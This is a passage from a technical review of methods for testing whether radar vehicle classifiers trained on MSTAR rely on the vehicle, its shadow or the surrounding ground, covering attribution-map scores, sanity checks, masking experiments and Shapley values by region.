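An attribution map of a radar chip can highlight the vehicle without reflecting how the classifier recognised it. Localisation scores measure whether the map falls on the vehicle or elsewhere. Scores for faithfulness, robustness and randomisation try to measure whether the map describes the classifier at all.

Many papers confuse whether a map can be trusted with whether it highlights the object. Bauer and colleagues instead treat localisation as a finding about the network, and consider that finding only as reliable as the map.

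### Where the map falls

Every localisation score needs a mask that marks the region of interest, such as the vehicle's pixels. The simplest score is relevance rank accuracy. If the region *P* has *n* pixels, let *H* be the *n* pixels with the highest attribution anywhere in the chip. The score is the share of them that lie in the region:

RRA = |*P* ∩ *H*| / *n*

Suppose a vehicle fills 400 pixels of a 128 by 128 chip, and 300 of the attribution map's 400 top-scored pixels lie on it. The map's score is 300/400, or 0.75. A random map would get about 400/16,384, or 0.024.

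The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle pixel has a higher attribution than a randomly chosen pixel elsewhere. A random map scores about 0.5 and a perfect map scores 1. Normalized scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages it over the vehicle pixels, so a random map scores about 0. Information gain compares the logarithms of the map's values at the vehicle pixels with those of a baseline map, which Bauer and colleagues filled with random numbers.

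The first three scores can miss attribution that is spread thinly over radar clutter. Suppose each of the 400 vehicle pixels has an attribution of 1, and each of the other 15,984 pixels has 0.05. Relevance rank accuracy and AUC are then both 1, and NSS is 6.3, the highest value possible for a region of this size. Yet the pixels outside the vehicle hold 799 units of attribution, two thirds of the total. Adding up the attribution in each region exposes the problem, as it does for maps judged by eye. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) does something similar for photographs, with tables that summarise maps over meaningful regions of the image. The tables revealed reliance on a shortcut that had hardly any effect on accuracy.

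### Whether the map describes the classifier

Faithfulness correlation tests a map's predictions. The test draws many random sets *S* of pixels, all of the same size, overwrites each set in turn and records how far the score falls. It then correlates these falls with the attribution that the map gave to the same pixels:

faithfulness = corr over *S* of ( Σᵢ∈*S* *a*ᵢ , *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *S* overwritten) )

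A value near 1 means that the map predicts which sets matter, and a value near 0 means that it doesn't.

This score favours maps built on the same assumptions as the test. If the classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses and the test paints pixels black, input times gradient gets exactly 1, because its value for each pixel equals the fall in the classifier's score when that pixel is blackened. The plain gradient usually gets less, although it describes the same classifier correctly. Sarpong and Commey report that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better engineering won't remove the disagreement.

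The usual robustness score is average sensitivity, which is the average distance between the original map and the maps recomputed after slightly perturbing the chip. Lower scores are considered better, on the assumption that nearly identical chips should have nearly identical maps. But a map that never changes gets a perfect score, and a faithful map has to change if a little extra speckle changes what the classifier relies on.

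Researchers also score a map's complexity, often by measuring its sparseness with the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal attribution and close to 1 if a single pixel has all of it. Sparse maps are easier to read, but a sparser map is not better for finding reliance on clutter. If the model relies on a cue spread over a field, an accurate map must spread attribution over the field too.

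Randomisation scores measure how much the map changes when something that should affect it is changed. The random logits score compares the map for the correct vehicle type with the map for another type chosen at random. The parameter randomisation test compares the trained network's map with the map from a copy with random weights. Low similarity is better in both tests.

### The Sandia comparison on SAMPLE

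Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories applied all these types of score to the six networks they had trained on SAMPLE's simulated chips. The networks ranged from ShuffleNet, with about 350,000 parameters, to VGG16, with 134 million. For each of 400 chips, the team computed 54 maps, one for each combination of network and attribution method. They used nine methods at their default settings: the plain gradient, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP, feature ablation and deconvolution.

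Most maps looked brightest near the vehicle. On chips of the M35, a cargo truck, all nine VGG16 maps had a bright spot at the tip of the vehicle. Because the methods are so different, their agreement is some evidence that the network used that spot, though several of them would highlight it anyway if it was also bright in the chip. The KernelSHAP maps looked noisy because the method's patches covered both vehicle and ground. The larger networks seemed to produce cleaner maps, but this may not generalise, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found no consistent gain from size in networks for photographs.

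The faithfulness scores depended heavily on the attribution method. MNASNet, a small network with about 840,000 parameters, had less faithful maps than the other networks under most methods, but its maps looked much more faithful under input times gradient, and it rose in the ranking. Only the two EfficientNets had faithful maps under deconvolution, while all six networks did under feature ablation. The plain gradient had low faithfulness for every network but scored well on sparseness. A paper that reported only one method and one score could therefore have supported almost any ranking of these networks.

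For localisation, the team marked the vehicle and the shadow in each chip automatically, by smoothing the speckle and picking out pixels that differ from their surroundings. VGG16's maps scored higher for the vehicle than for the shadow on AUC, NSS and relevance rank accuracy, while MNASNet's maps separated the two less clearly. Information gain gave a similar result. Across all the networks, the vehicle and shadow scores formed two distinct groups, except for MNASNet's shadow scores. Bauer and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that VGG16 relies more heavily on the vehicle than MNASNet does.

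That conclusion may be right, but MNASNet's maps also scored lower on faithfulness under most methods, so they may be less focused only because they describe the network badly. Maps also differ with a network's architecture and stage of training, and these differences can be mistaken for differences in what the networks rely on. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, computed Grad-CAM maps for 90 versions of three networks at different stages of training. VGG16's maps were the sparsest and changed most under small perturbations, while ConvNeXt's changed least.

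The result on shadows is weaker still. Many of the methods use a black reference image, which hides the shadow, so Bauer and colleagues recommend deconvolution, the plain gradient and input times gradient for studying it. But input times gradient also hides the shadow. Deconvolution is doubtful because theoretical work by Nie and colleagues found that it partly reconstructs the input image, whatever the network has learned. This leaves the plain gradient, which had low faithfulness on all six networks.

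The team did not score the clutter as a separate region. The networks were trained on simulated chips, where the ground is probably of little use for identifying the vehicle, so the study is a weak test of whether networks rely on grass.

Bauer and colleagues sensibly recommend using several methods and several scores. But similar methods tended to produce similar maps in their results, so agreement among three gradient-based maps is closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

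### When the map falls off the vehicle

An attribution map may highlight the surroundings for at least three reasons. The classifier may use the background as a shortcut. The map may be wrong, because of a coarse grid, noise or a badly chosen reference. Or the highlighted pixels may contain real information about the vehicle, in its shadow, in layover or in echoes that bounced off the ground.

The position of a highlight helps to identify its cause. A highlight directly behind the vehicle, on the side away from the radar, may well be the shadow or a multipath echo. One in a far corner of the chip can hardly be either, so it probably comes from a shortcut or a bad map. Position isn't enough to distinguish those two, and neither is a poor faithfulness score, which makes a bad map more likely but doesn't rule out a shortcut. The only way to settle it is to change the ground and record whether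 the classifier's answer changes.

There is a further possibility that analysts easily overlook. Suppose that the radar's gain varies from chip to chip. In a logarithmic chip, the vehicle's pixels then have brightness *t* + *g*, where *t* depends on the vehicle type and *g* on the gain, while the ground has brightness *g*. The best classifier subtracts one from the other:

*f* = (*t* + *g*) − *g* = *t*

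The ground has a weight of −1 in this score, so a correct map highlights it. Yet the ground alone contains no information about the type, and the classifier is not using it as a shortcut. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature salience* that attribution methods commonly highlight suppressors and get higher faithfulness scores for doing so. In a sense the higher scores are correct, because overwriting the ground would change the output. A faithful map that highlights the ground therefore can't by itself show that a classifier has learned a shortcut.

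### When the map falls on the vehicle

A map that highlights the vehicle is more reassuring than it should be, partly because a map can only highlight what is in the chip. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network that learned to use an artificial patch in its training photographs and then often classified sheep as cows when the patch was missing. Grad-CAM, applied to one of these errors, highlighted the sheep and could not show that the missing patch was the cause. Similarly, a radar network could classify a BMP2 on an unfamiliar field as a T72 because the BMP2's usual ground is missing. The map might well highlight the vehicle, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network had relied on the vehicle's features and misclassified them.

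Bauer and colleagues cite a related warning from Cynthia Rudin, a critic of such explanations, that the maps for correctly and incorrectly classified images can look much the same. Showing that the maps highlight the vehicle in correctly classified images therefore shows little unless the maps for misclassified images are included for comparison.

The larger problem is that many attribution methods highlight bright areas regardless of what the network has learned, and the vehicle is usually the brightest thing in the chip.

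### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed how serious this problem can be in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained networks, including the photograph classifier Inception v3, with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input. After each step they recomputed the maps and compared them with the originals. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training set. Such a network has learned nothing about how images relate to their correct labels, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

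The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both checks. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps barely changed as the weights were destroyed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no network.

Integrated Gradients and input times gradient gave intermediate results. The signs of their values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, and the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero. But when the comparison ignored signs, as many displays do, the maps stayed similar to the originals. The outline of a bird in one photograph remained visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized, because both methods multiply by the image.

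This problem is probably worse for radar chips, since the effect was strongest for images with an empty background. Suppose a network has learned nothing, so its gradients are random numbers from a normal distribution, and a 400-pixel vehicle is uniformly ten times as bright as the ground. If the map is the input times the gradient, with signs ignored, about 312 of the top 400 pixels would lie on the vehicle. The relevance rank accuracy would be 0.78, slightly better than in the earlier example.

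Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend the methods that failed. They argue that if an image contains only one centred object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to that object. The correct maps for the two networks would then be similar, so the similarity would not count against the method. To avoid this, they built tasks in which the correct map was known and a random network could not produce it by accident. In one task, each image contained a handwritten digit and sometimes an added shape. One network learned to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

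MSTAR chips, with a single vehicle in the middle, are very close to the case that Yona and Greenfeld warn about, so a failed randomisation test on them is ambiguous. But whatever the cause of the failure, the maps are no more useful, because if a trained and an untrained network both highlight the vehicle, an analyst can't tell from the map which network produced it. A radar version of their experiment would train two networks on the same chips, one to name the vehicle and the other to name the type of ground, and check whether the highlight moves.

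Passing the test also proves little. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) is a good example of how to report it. Its maps look like edge drawings, so the paper randomised every weight, recomputed the maps of 100 photographs and compared them with the originals. The correlation was 0.28, and the selected regions shared only 4% of their combined area. The maps evidently depended on the weights, but noise can also make two maps differ. Göller and colleagues got similarities at or near zero for Grad-CAM, which would be excellent at face value, but they blamed noise and judged the test unsuitable for that method. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) likewise uses the test only to complement others.

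Papers on transformers often do not give enough information to repeat such a test. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a closely related method to these networks. Most did not fully explain how they had adapted the method, although the choice of layer and the treatment of tokens can change the map substantially.

### Bright cues and learned cues

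The randomisation tests compare a trained network with a broken one. An analyst has the harder problem of telling a working network that relies on a shortcut from one that doesn't. Clark and colleagues built such networks with 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. For another, they put it on half of each, so that it didn't indicate the animal. They trained a third group without the watermark. The first group learned the shortcut. Its AUC, here a measure of how well the classifier separates cats from dogs, fell from 0.92 on matched test images to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the animal.

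Five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks, giving it roughly twice the average importance of the image, and highlighted it most in networks trained without watermarks. Whether a test image had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% to 3%.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect conspicuous features of the test image and are largely independent of the network. The evidence for this is less clear than it looks, because a watermark can affect a network that has never seen one. The third group's AUC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images had the watermark, so a map that highlighted the watermark was not necessarily wrong. The experiment does establish that a highlight on a cue is very weak evidence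 that the network learned to use the cue as a shortcut. This conclusion is narrower, but it is still a problem for using the maps to check whether a network relies on the background.

In a second experiment, whose result is harder to explain away, Clark and colleagues reversed the coding of brightness, so that high numbers meant dark, and retrained the networks. The pictures contained the same information and accuracy was about the same, but under two of the methods the watermark's importance fell from above average to below average. This is probably because these methods tend to treat zero as "nothing there", and zero now meant white. On radar chips, the same change could move the highlight from the bright vehicle to its dark shadow.

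The study used only one standard convolutional design, did not test Grad-CAM, and did not control how informative the animals were. Still, a vehicle in a radar chip is at least as conspicuous as a translucent watermark, and there is no obvious reason for the methods to do better on radar chips.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Maps became popular for finding shortcuts partly because of striking successes, such as a horse classifier whose map highlighted a photographer's watermark. A person recognises a cue like that as soon as the map highlights it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

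Researchers trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding one of three shortcuts to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a network used the shortcut, they added it to images of other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the shortcut's class. Networks that switched on more than 85% of these images counted as shortcut networks, and those that switched on less than 10% counted as normal. This check measures reliance directly, by changing the image and observing the answer, so it needs no attribution map.

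The table gives the similarity of maps for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, on a scale where 1 means identical. The ideal map highlights only the tag. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
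| Normal network on tagged images, and the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and normal network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

If the tag is in the image, the maps highlight it for the shortcut network, but they also highlight it for normal networks that ignore it, which is a false alarm. On untagged images, the user would have to notice something odd about the shortcut network's maps. These maps did differ from a normal network's, since values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity by the team's own rule of thumb. But a user with only one network could not see this difference, because they would have no other maps for comparison.

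All of the methods struggled with the blurred background, even when the blur was in the image. Of the three, the blurred background is the closest to the situation in radar. A hospital tag is a compact object in one place, but the ground in one field differs from the ground in another in speckle and average brightness, which no analyst would recognise in a heat map.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. The median rating for shortcut networks was 4 with no explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people were warned about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the shortcut networks, with a median of 2, had received the warning and used TCAV, a different tool that measures reliance on a concept the user specifies.

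*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is a direct reply with a more hopeful conclusion, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut. This is a fair test of whether an explanation contains information about the shortcut, but it doesn't show whether someone with a single suspect network could extract that information. In radar work, a comparison network without the shortcut is at least conceivable, since a simulator can place every vehicle on the same kind of ground.

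More recent methods look for patterns across a whole dataset instead of having a person inspect one map at a time. An early example, SpRAy, groups the maps of many images to reveal the different strategies a network uses (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026). Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, use correlations between ranked attributions to locate shortcuts that people can't see, such as signs of a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) argues that pooling maps over a dataset assumes a shortcut contributes in the same place in every image, and instead groups maps by recurring spatial patterns.

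In MSTAR chips, the vehicle is always in the middle and its shadow always lies on the side away from the radar, so pooled maps could separate reliance on the shadow from reliance on the grass better than any single map. But the texture of a field has no fixed place. In a map pooled over thousands of chips, reliance on it would probably appear as a faint, even signal across the ground, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise.

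## Hiding the vehicle, its shadow or the ground from a trained classifier

In a masking test, the researcher hides one region of every test chip, runs the trained classifier on the rest and counts the correct answers. This requires no attribution map. A classifier that relies only on the vehicle should be just as accurate when the ground is hidden.

The researcher first needs a mask for each region. For MSTAR's standard chips, most groups use SARbake, a public set of target, shadow and clutter masks derived from 3D computer models of the vehicles. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that some of these masks do not quite match the radar image, so a shadow mask may include a little of the vehicle or the grass.

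### Accuracy with regions blacked out

Belloni and colleagues ran the most detailed test of this kind on their version of AlexNet. They trained it on whole MSTAR chips, then set one or two regions of each test chip to black, in every combination, and ran the network again without retraining it. The table gives the percentage of chips it identified correctly.

| Vehicle | Whole chip | Target only | Shadow only | Clutter only | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter hidden |
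|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 97 | 4 |
| BMP2 | 96 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| BRDM2 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 88 | 13 | 9 |
| BTR60 | 97 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 23 |
| BTR70 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 70 | 29 | 98 | 5 |
| D7 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 87 |
| T62 | 99 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| T72 | 97 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| ZIL131 | 97 | 36 | 48 | 97 | 97 | 74 | 34 |
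| ZSU23-4 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 99 |
| All | 98 | 34 | 16 | 23 | 27 | 65 | 33 |

Hiding the ground lowered the network's accuracy by 65 percentage points, nearly as much as the 71 points it lost when the vehicle was missing. The network scored only 34% on the vehicle alone, but a vehicle's echoes can contain enough information to classify it. Heiligers and Huizing reported 97.2% for target-only input. This network was trained on whole chips and evidently came to need more than the vehicle.

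Accuracy varied widely around the averages, depending on the vehicle type. The network recognised the ZSU23-4 from the vehicle alone in 99% of chips. It recognised the BTR70 from the vehicle alone in only 6% of chips, but from the surrounding ground alone in 70%. The results for the D7 bulldozer are harder to explain. The network was right 88% of the time when only the vehicle was visible, but only 15% of the time when the ground was visible too, although every training chip had contained ground.

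Belloni and colleagues conclude that the shadow is the region the network uses least. They also caution that the shadow was already dark, so blackening it changes the chip little. Yet accuracy fell by 33 points on average, and by at least 23 points for seven of the ten types, which is surprising for a change that is hard to see. The network may have used the faint noise inside the shadow, the shadow masks may have covered useful pixels next to it, or perfectly flat black may itself disturb the network.

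### Occlusion maps for whole vehicle types

The same paper extends sliding-window occlusion from single chips to groups of chips. Belloni and colleagues turned and shifted the MSTAR chips so that every vehicle sat in the same place and faced right. They trained a network on these chips, and it scored 98.5%. They then covered the same 11 by 11 pixel square in all the test chips of one vehicle type, recorded the share the network still identified, moved the square by 5 pixels and repeated. A low value in the resulting map marks a place the network needed to identify that type.

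For the 2S1, BMP2, T72 and ZSU23-4, the lowest values lay towards the rear of the vehicle's centre, at its highest part, which on a tank is the turret. The D7's cabin and front blade also mattered. When the team grouped the chips by orientation instead of type, the side facing the radar was usually critical, which makes sense because that side returns the strongest echoes. Shadows could hardly show up in the maps for single types, because rotating all the vehicles to face the same way leaves their shadows pointing in every direction, so no single square covers the shadow in all the chips.

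For the BRDM2 and BTR70, however, covering part of the vehicle did less harm than covering part of the surroundings. Belloni and colleagues attribute this to the link between vehicle and ground in MSTAR. The result is consistent with the first experiment, in which both types were classified unusually well when the vehicle was hidden.

The team also trained a network without data augmentation (random shifts of the training chips). It scored 95.1%, but its maps were blurrier, and it seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle for the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131. Augmentation seems to help, but a shift moves the vehicle and the grass around it together, so each vehicle type still appears with its own field. The network that lost 65 points without the ground had been trained with the same random shifts.

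Belloni and colleagues had also imaged models of a T64, a T72 and a BMP1, each about 1.5 m long, in a laboratory, with different backgrounds for training and testing. The critical areas lay on the vehicle for all three types. Leaving out augmentation reduced accuracy from 91% to 67%, compared with a loss of about 3 points in MSTAR. Perhaps the ground shared by MSTAR's training and test images compensates when a classifier has learned little about the vehicles, but the laboratory set is also harder in other ways. For instance, its models are mostly plastic, and its augmentation included synthetic noise.

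The map for the ZIL131 truck had no critical area. One explanation is that several parts of the truck are each enough to identify it, so covering one of them doesn't change the classification. Belloni and colleagues also suggest that the network may output "ZIL131" whenever it is uncertain, which would affect how to interpret the whole table.

### What a black region does to a trained network

A chip with a flat black region is unlike anything in the training data, so a fall in accuracy may come from the black pixels rather than the missing information. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect, which they call missingness bias, in photographs. When they blacked out small squares, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, which resemble a picture with black squares in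 it. With a quarter of the image hidden, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original subject, even when they blacked out the least important squares first.

Black areas in a radar chip look like shadow, so blacking out the vehicle merges it with its own shadow, and blacking out the ground makes the vehicle appear surrounded by a much larger shadow.

The ZIL131's score of 97% on clutter alone can be misleading. If the network answered "ZIL131" for every clutter-only chip, it would get 100% of the ZIL131 chips right without using anything in the ground. Something close to this could have happened, because the network got only 14% of the clutter-only chips right on average across the other nine types, and many of its wrong answers may have been "ZIL131". The accuracy figures don't show how many were, but a table of the wrong answers would. The ground identifies the truck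 only if the network answers "ZIL131" much less often for other vehicles' ground than for the truck's own.

There is a simple number for this kind of distortion. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, compare how often the network gives each answer before and after masking:

bias = Σₖ *q*ₖ ln(*q*ₖ / *p*ₖ)

Here *p*ₖ is the share of whole images that get answer *k*, and *q*ₖ is the share of masked images that get it. The value is 0 if masking leaves these shares unchanged. With ten equally common vehicle types and a network that always answers "ZIL131" to masked images, the value is ln 10, or about 2.3. Sridhar and colleagues apply this measure to randomly masked images, but anyone with the network could also compute it for Belloni's masks. A high value would suggest that the accuracies for single types mean little.

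For radar chips, the most useful evidence comes from comparing different fills for the hidden area. Peng, Xie and colleagues (*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*, 2023) trained six networks on whole MSTAR chips. In the test chips, they kept the vehicle and its shadow but replaced the ground with black, random noise of moderate brightness, or real ground cut from large scenes recorded by the same radar. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

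| Network | Accuracy on whole chips | Loss with black | Loss with noise | Loss with other real ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 97.9% | 55.5 | 27.7 | 47.6 |
| AM-CNN | 97.7% | 62.4 | 28.0 | 48.9 |
| MVGGNet | 97.0% | 78.2 | 53.4 | 69.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 98.4% | 73.4 | 68.0 | 56.7 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 96.1% | 85.9 | 41.5 | 72.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 98.0% | 83.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |

Black fill lowered accuracy the most for every network, and it reduced ShuffleNetV2's accuracy to chance level. The average drop was 73 points with black, 60 with real ground and 46 with noise. A test with black fill therefore exaggerates the effect of hiding part of the image, by an amount that varies between networks. A-ConvNet's accuracy could fall by 28 or 56 points depending only on the fill.

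But the objection doesn't explain away the main finding. Real ground from the same radar isn't unfamiliar to the classifier the way flat black is, yet swapping it in still lowered accuracy by 48 to 73 points, with the vehicle and shadow unchanged. This is much better evidence of reliance on the ground than any result with black fill. The pasted ground does meet the vehicle at an artificial seam, and the vehicle's pixels still contain echoes that bounced between the vehicle and its original ground, but these flaws seem unlikely to account for losses this large.

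In five of the six networks, noise did less harm than real ground. A real patch may resemble the field of another vehicle type and push the network towards that type, whereas noise resembles no particular field. If so, the noise fill measures how much the network depends on its familiar ground, while the real-ground fill also measures how far unfamiliar ground can mislead it.

Other remedies avoid choosing a fill. Jain and colleagues gave a vision transformer only the visible patches, and it mostly kept its original answers even with large parts of the picture missing, although they had not trained it on incomplete pictures. They also reduced the bias in the ResNet by blacking out random squares during training, but this changes the network being tested. Shaya masks both the training and test chips for the same reason. This measures how much information a region contains, not how much a network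 trained on whole chips relies on it.

Sridhar and colleagues leave the network unchanged and correct its scores with a matrix and an offset. They fit these so that the corrected scores for a masked image lead to the answer that the network gave for the complete image. The correction takes little computation, and it improved LIME and SHAP explanations of a brain-scan classifier. Its drawback as a check for shortcuts is that the fitting rewards anything in the scores that helps to recover the original answer, including traces of the ground that had not affected the classifier's choice. The corrected classifier might therefore seem to rely on those traces.

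Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, use a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic MSTAR chip. They compute Shapley values for those numbers instead of for pixels, convert the result back into a map of the chip, and blend it with an ordinary SHAP map. The blended map predicted the effect of small changes to the chip better than ordinary SHAP did. But a generator trained on MSTAR also learns which ground goes with which vehicle, so it would tend to put a T72 on the T72's usual field. The informative chip is a T72 on another vehicle's field, which the generator would be unlikely to produce.

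### One number for each region

Belloni's table gives several answers to the question of how much the ground matters. Hiding the clutter costs 65 points, but revealing it in an otherwise black chip adds only about 13. A Shapley value, which averages over all the orders of revealing the regions, combines such figures into one. Write T, S and C for target, shadow and clutter, and *v* for the accuracy with the listed regions visible. There are six orders. T comes first in two of them and last in two, and it comes second once after S and once after C, so

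*φ*(T) = ⅓[*v*(T) − *v*(∅)] + ⅙[*v*(TS) − *v*(S)] + ⅙[*v*(TC) − *v*(C)] + ⅓[*v*(TSC) − *v*(SC)]

The only figure missing from the table is *v*(∅), the accuracy on a completely black chip. The network must give the same answer to every such chip, so its accuracy is the share of that one type in the test set, or about 10%. With this value,

*φ*(T) = ⅓(34 − 10) + ⅙(33 − 16) + ⅙(65 − 23) + ⅓(98 − 27) = 41.5 points

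The same calculation gives 33.0 points for the clutter and 13.5 for the shadow. The three values add up to 88, the difference between 98% accuracy on whole chips and 10% on black ones. The vehicle accounts for 47% of that total, the clutter 38% and the shadow 15%. A different guess for *v*(∅) would raise or lower all three values equally, so the vehicle's lead of 8.5 points over the clutter doesn't depend on that guess.

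The network's guess for a black chip does matter for a single type, because *v*(∅) is then either 0 or 100%. If the guess is neither "BTR70" nor "ZSU23-4", clutter contributes 75 points for the BTR70, the vehicle 31 and the shadow −6, while for the ZSU23-4 the vehicle contributes 92, the shadow 10 and clutter −3. For the ZIL131, clutter contributes 34.5 points if the network guesses "ZIL131" and 68 if it guesses anything else.

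A related quantity, the Shapley interaction, measures how much two regions add together beyond what each adds separately. For T and C it is

*B*(TC) = ½[*v*(TC) − *v*(T) − *v*(C) + *v*(∅)] + ½[*v*(TSC) − *v*(TS) − *v*(SC) + *v*(S)]

The first bracket applies when the shadow is hidden and the second when it is visible. If either region alone were enough for the right answer, the interaction would be negative. For Belloni's network, the interaction between vehicle and ground is ½(18) + ½(54) = 36 points, compared with 16 for shadow and ground and 11 for vehicle and shadow. The network apparently uses the vehicle and the ground in combination, and does badly with either one alone.

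Part of this may again come from the black fill, though. If a network scored 98% on complete chips but guessed whenever any region was black, every region would have a Shapley value of 29.3 points, a third of the total, and every pair would have an interaction of 44. Nearly equal shares with strong interactions may therefore mean that a network fails on masked chips, not that it uses all three regions equally. Belloni's network clearly differs from this example, because the shadow's share is so small, but its interactions are probably too high.

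### Region shares in eight networks

Li and colleagues computed Shapley values for the three regions in eight networks trained on MSTAR. Unlike the calculation above, they used the network's raw score for the correct type as *v* instead of its accuracy, and they filled hidden regions with the absolute values of random noise instead of black. A black fill would have made a hidden shadow almost the same as a visible one. Raw scores vary in size from network to network, so they report each region's share, which is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all three values with signs ignored.

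| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 40.8% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 92.8% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 93.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 95.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 34.5% | 26.1% | 39.4% | 95.8% |
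| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% |

The clutter had a larger share than the vehicle in half of these networks. The most accurate network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, got about half its score from the clutter, so choosing among the eight by test accuracy would have meant picking the one that relied on it most. AM-CNN was only one point less accurate and had the lowest clutter share.

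The shares for A-ConvNet are close to those calculated from Belloni's table, despite the different network, fill and performance measure. MVGGNet's nearly equal shares for the three regions are more doubtful. It also had the strongest interactions between the shadow and each of the other regions, so its results fit the pattern of a network that fails when any region is missing. Noise is a better fill than black, but images filled with noise are still unlike the training data.

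The interaction between vehicle and clutter was the strongest of the three in every network except MVGGNet, and in A-ConvNet it was nearly three times as strong as the next strongest. Li and colleagues also tracked the values during training. A-ConvNet's clutter share rose early, so they conclude that the network focuses first on differences in the background. Interactions between regions grew as training went on.

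The shares depend on how each group set up the calculation. Peng and colleagues used the confidence in the correct type on test chips and found a clutter share of 24% for A-ConvNet, where Li and colleagues had found 36%. The two groups agree to within two points for AM-CNN and MVGGNet. Peng and colleagues' figure for MobileNetV2 is 44%, but the shares for its three regions add up to 109%, more than a confidence can be, so at least one of them is probably wrong. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) divides the chip into only target and clutter, and reports a clutter share of 56% for MVGGNet. It presumably counts the shadow as clutter, and the network was trained for a different test, in which the scene changes. Clutter shares are therefore useful for comparing networks within one study, but a figure such as "36% of the decision" shouldn't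 be taken literally.

Li and colleagues also found that the vehicle can lower A-ConvNet's score for the correct type. The target region had a negative value for the four types with the brightest ground relative to the vehicle (BTR70, BMP2, BRDM2 and BTR60), meaning that replacing the vehicle with noise raised that score, averaged over the possible orders. This suggests that the network had learned to recognise these types mainly by their surroundings. It doesn't prove that the network would do better without the vehicle, because the vehicle may have lowered the other nine scores even more. The four types include the BRDM2 and BTR70, the two for which Belloni's occlusion maps showed more reliance on the ground than on the vehicle.

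### Why the ground identifies the vehicle

The explanation that Li and colleagues offer has two parts, brightness and texture. They measure brightness by the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the mean pixel value in the target region with the mean in the clutter region:

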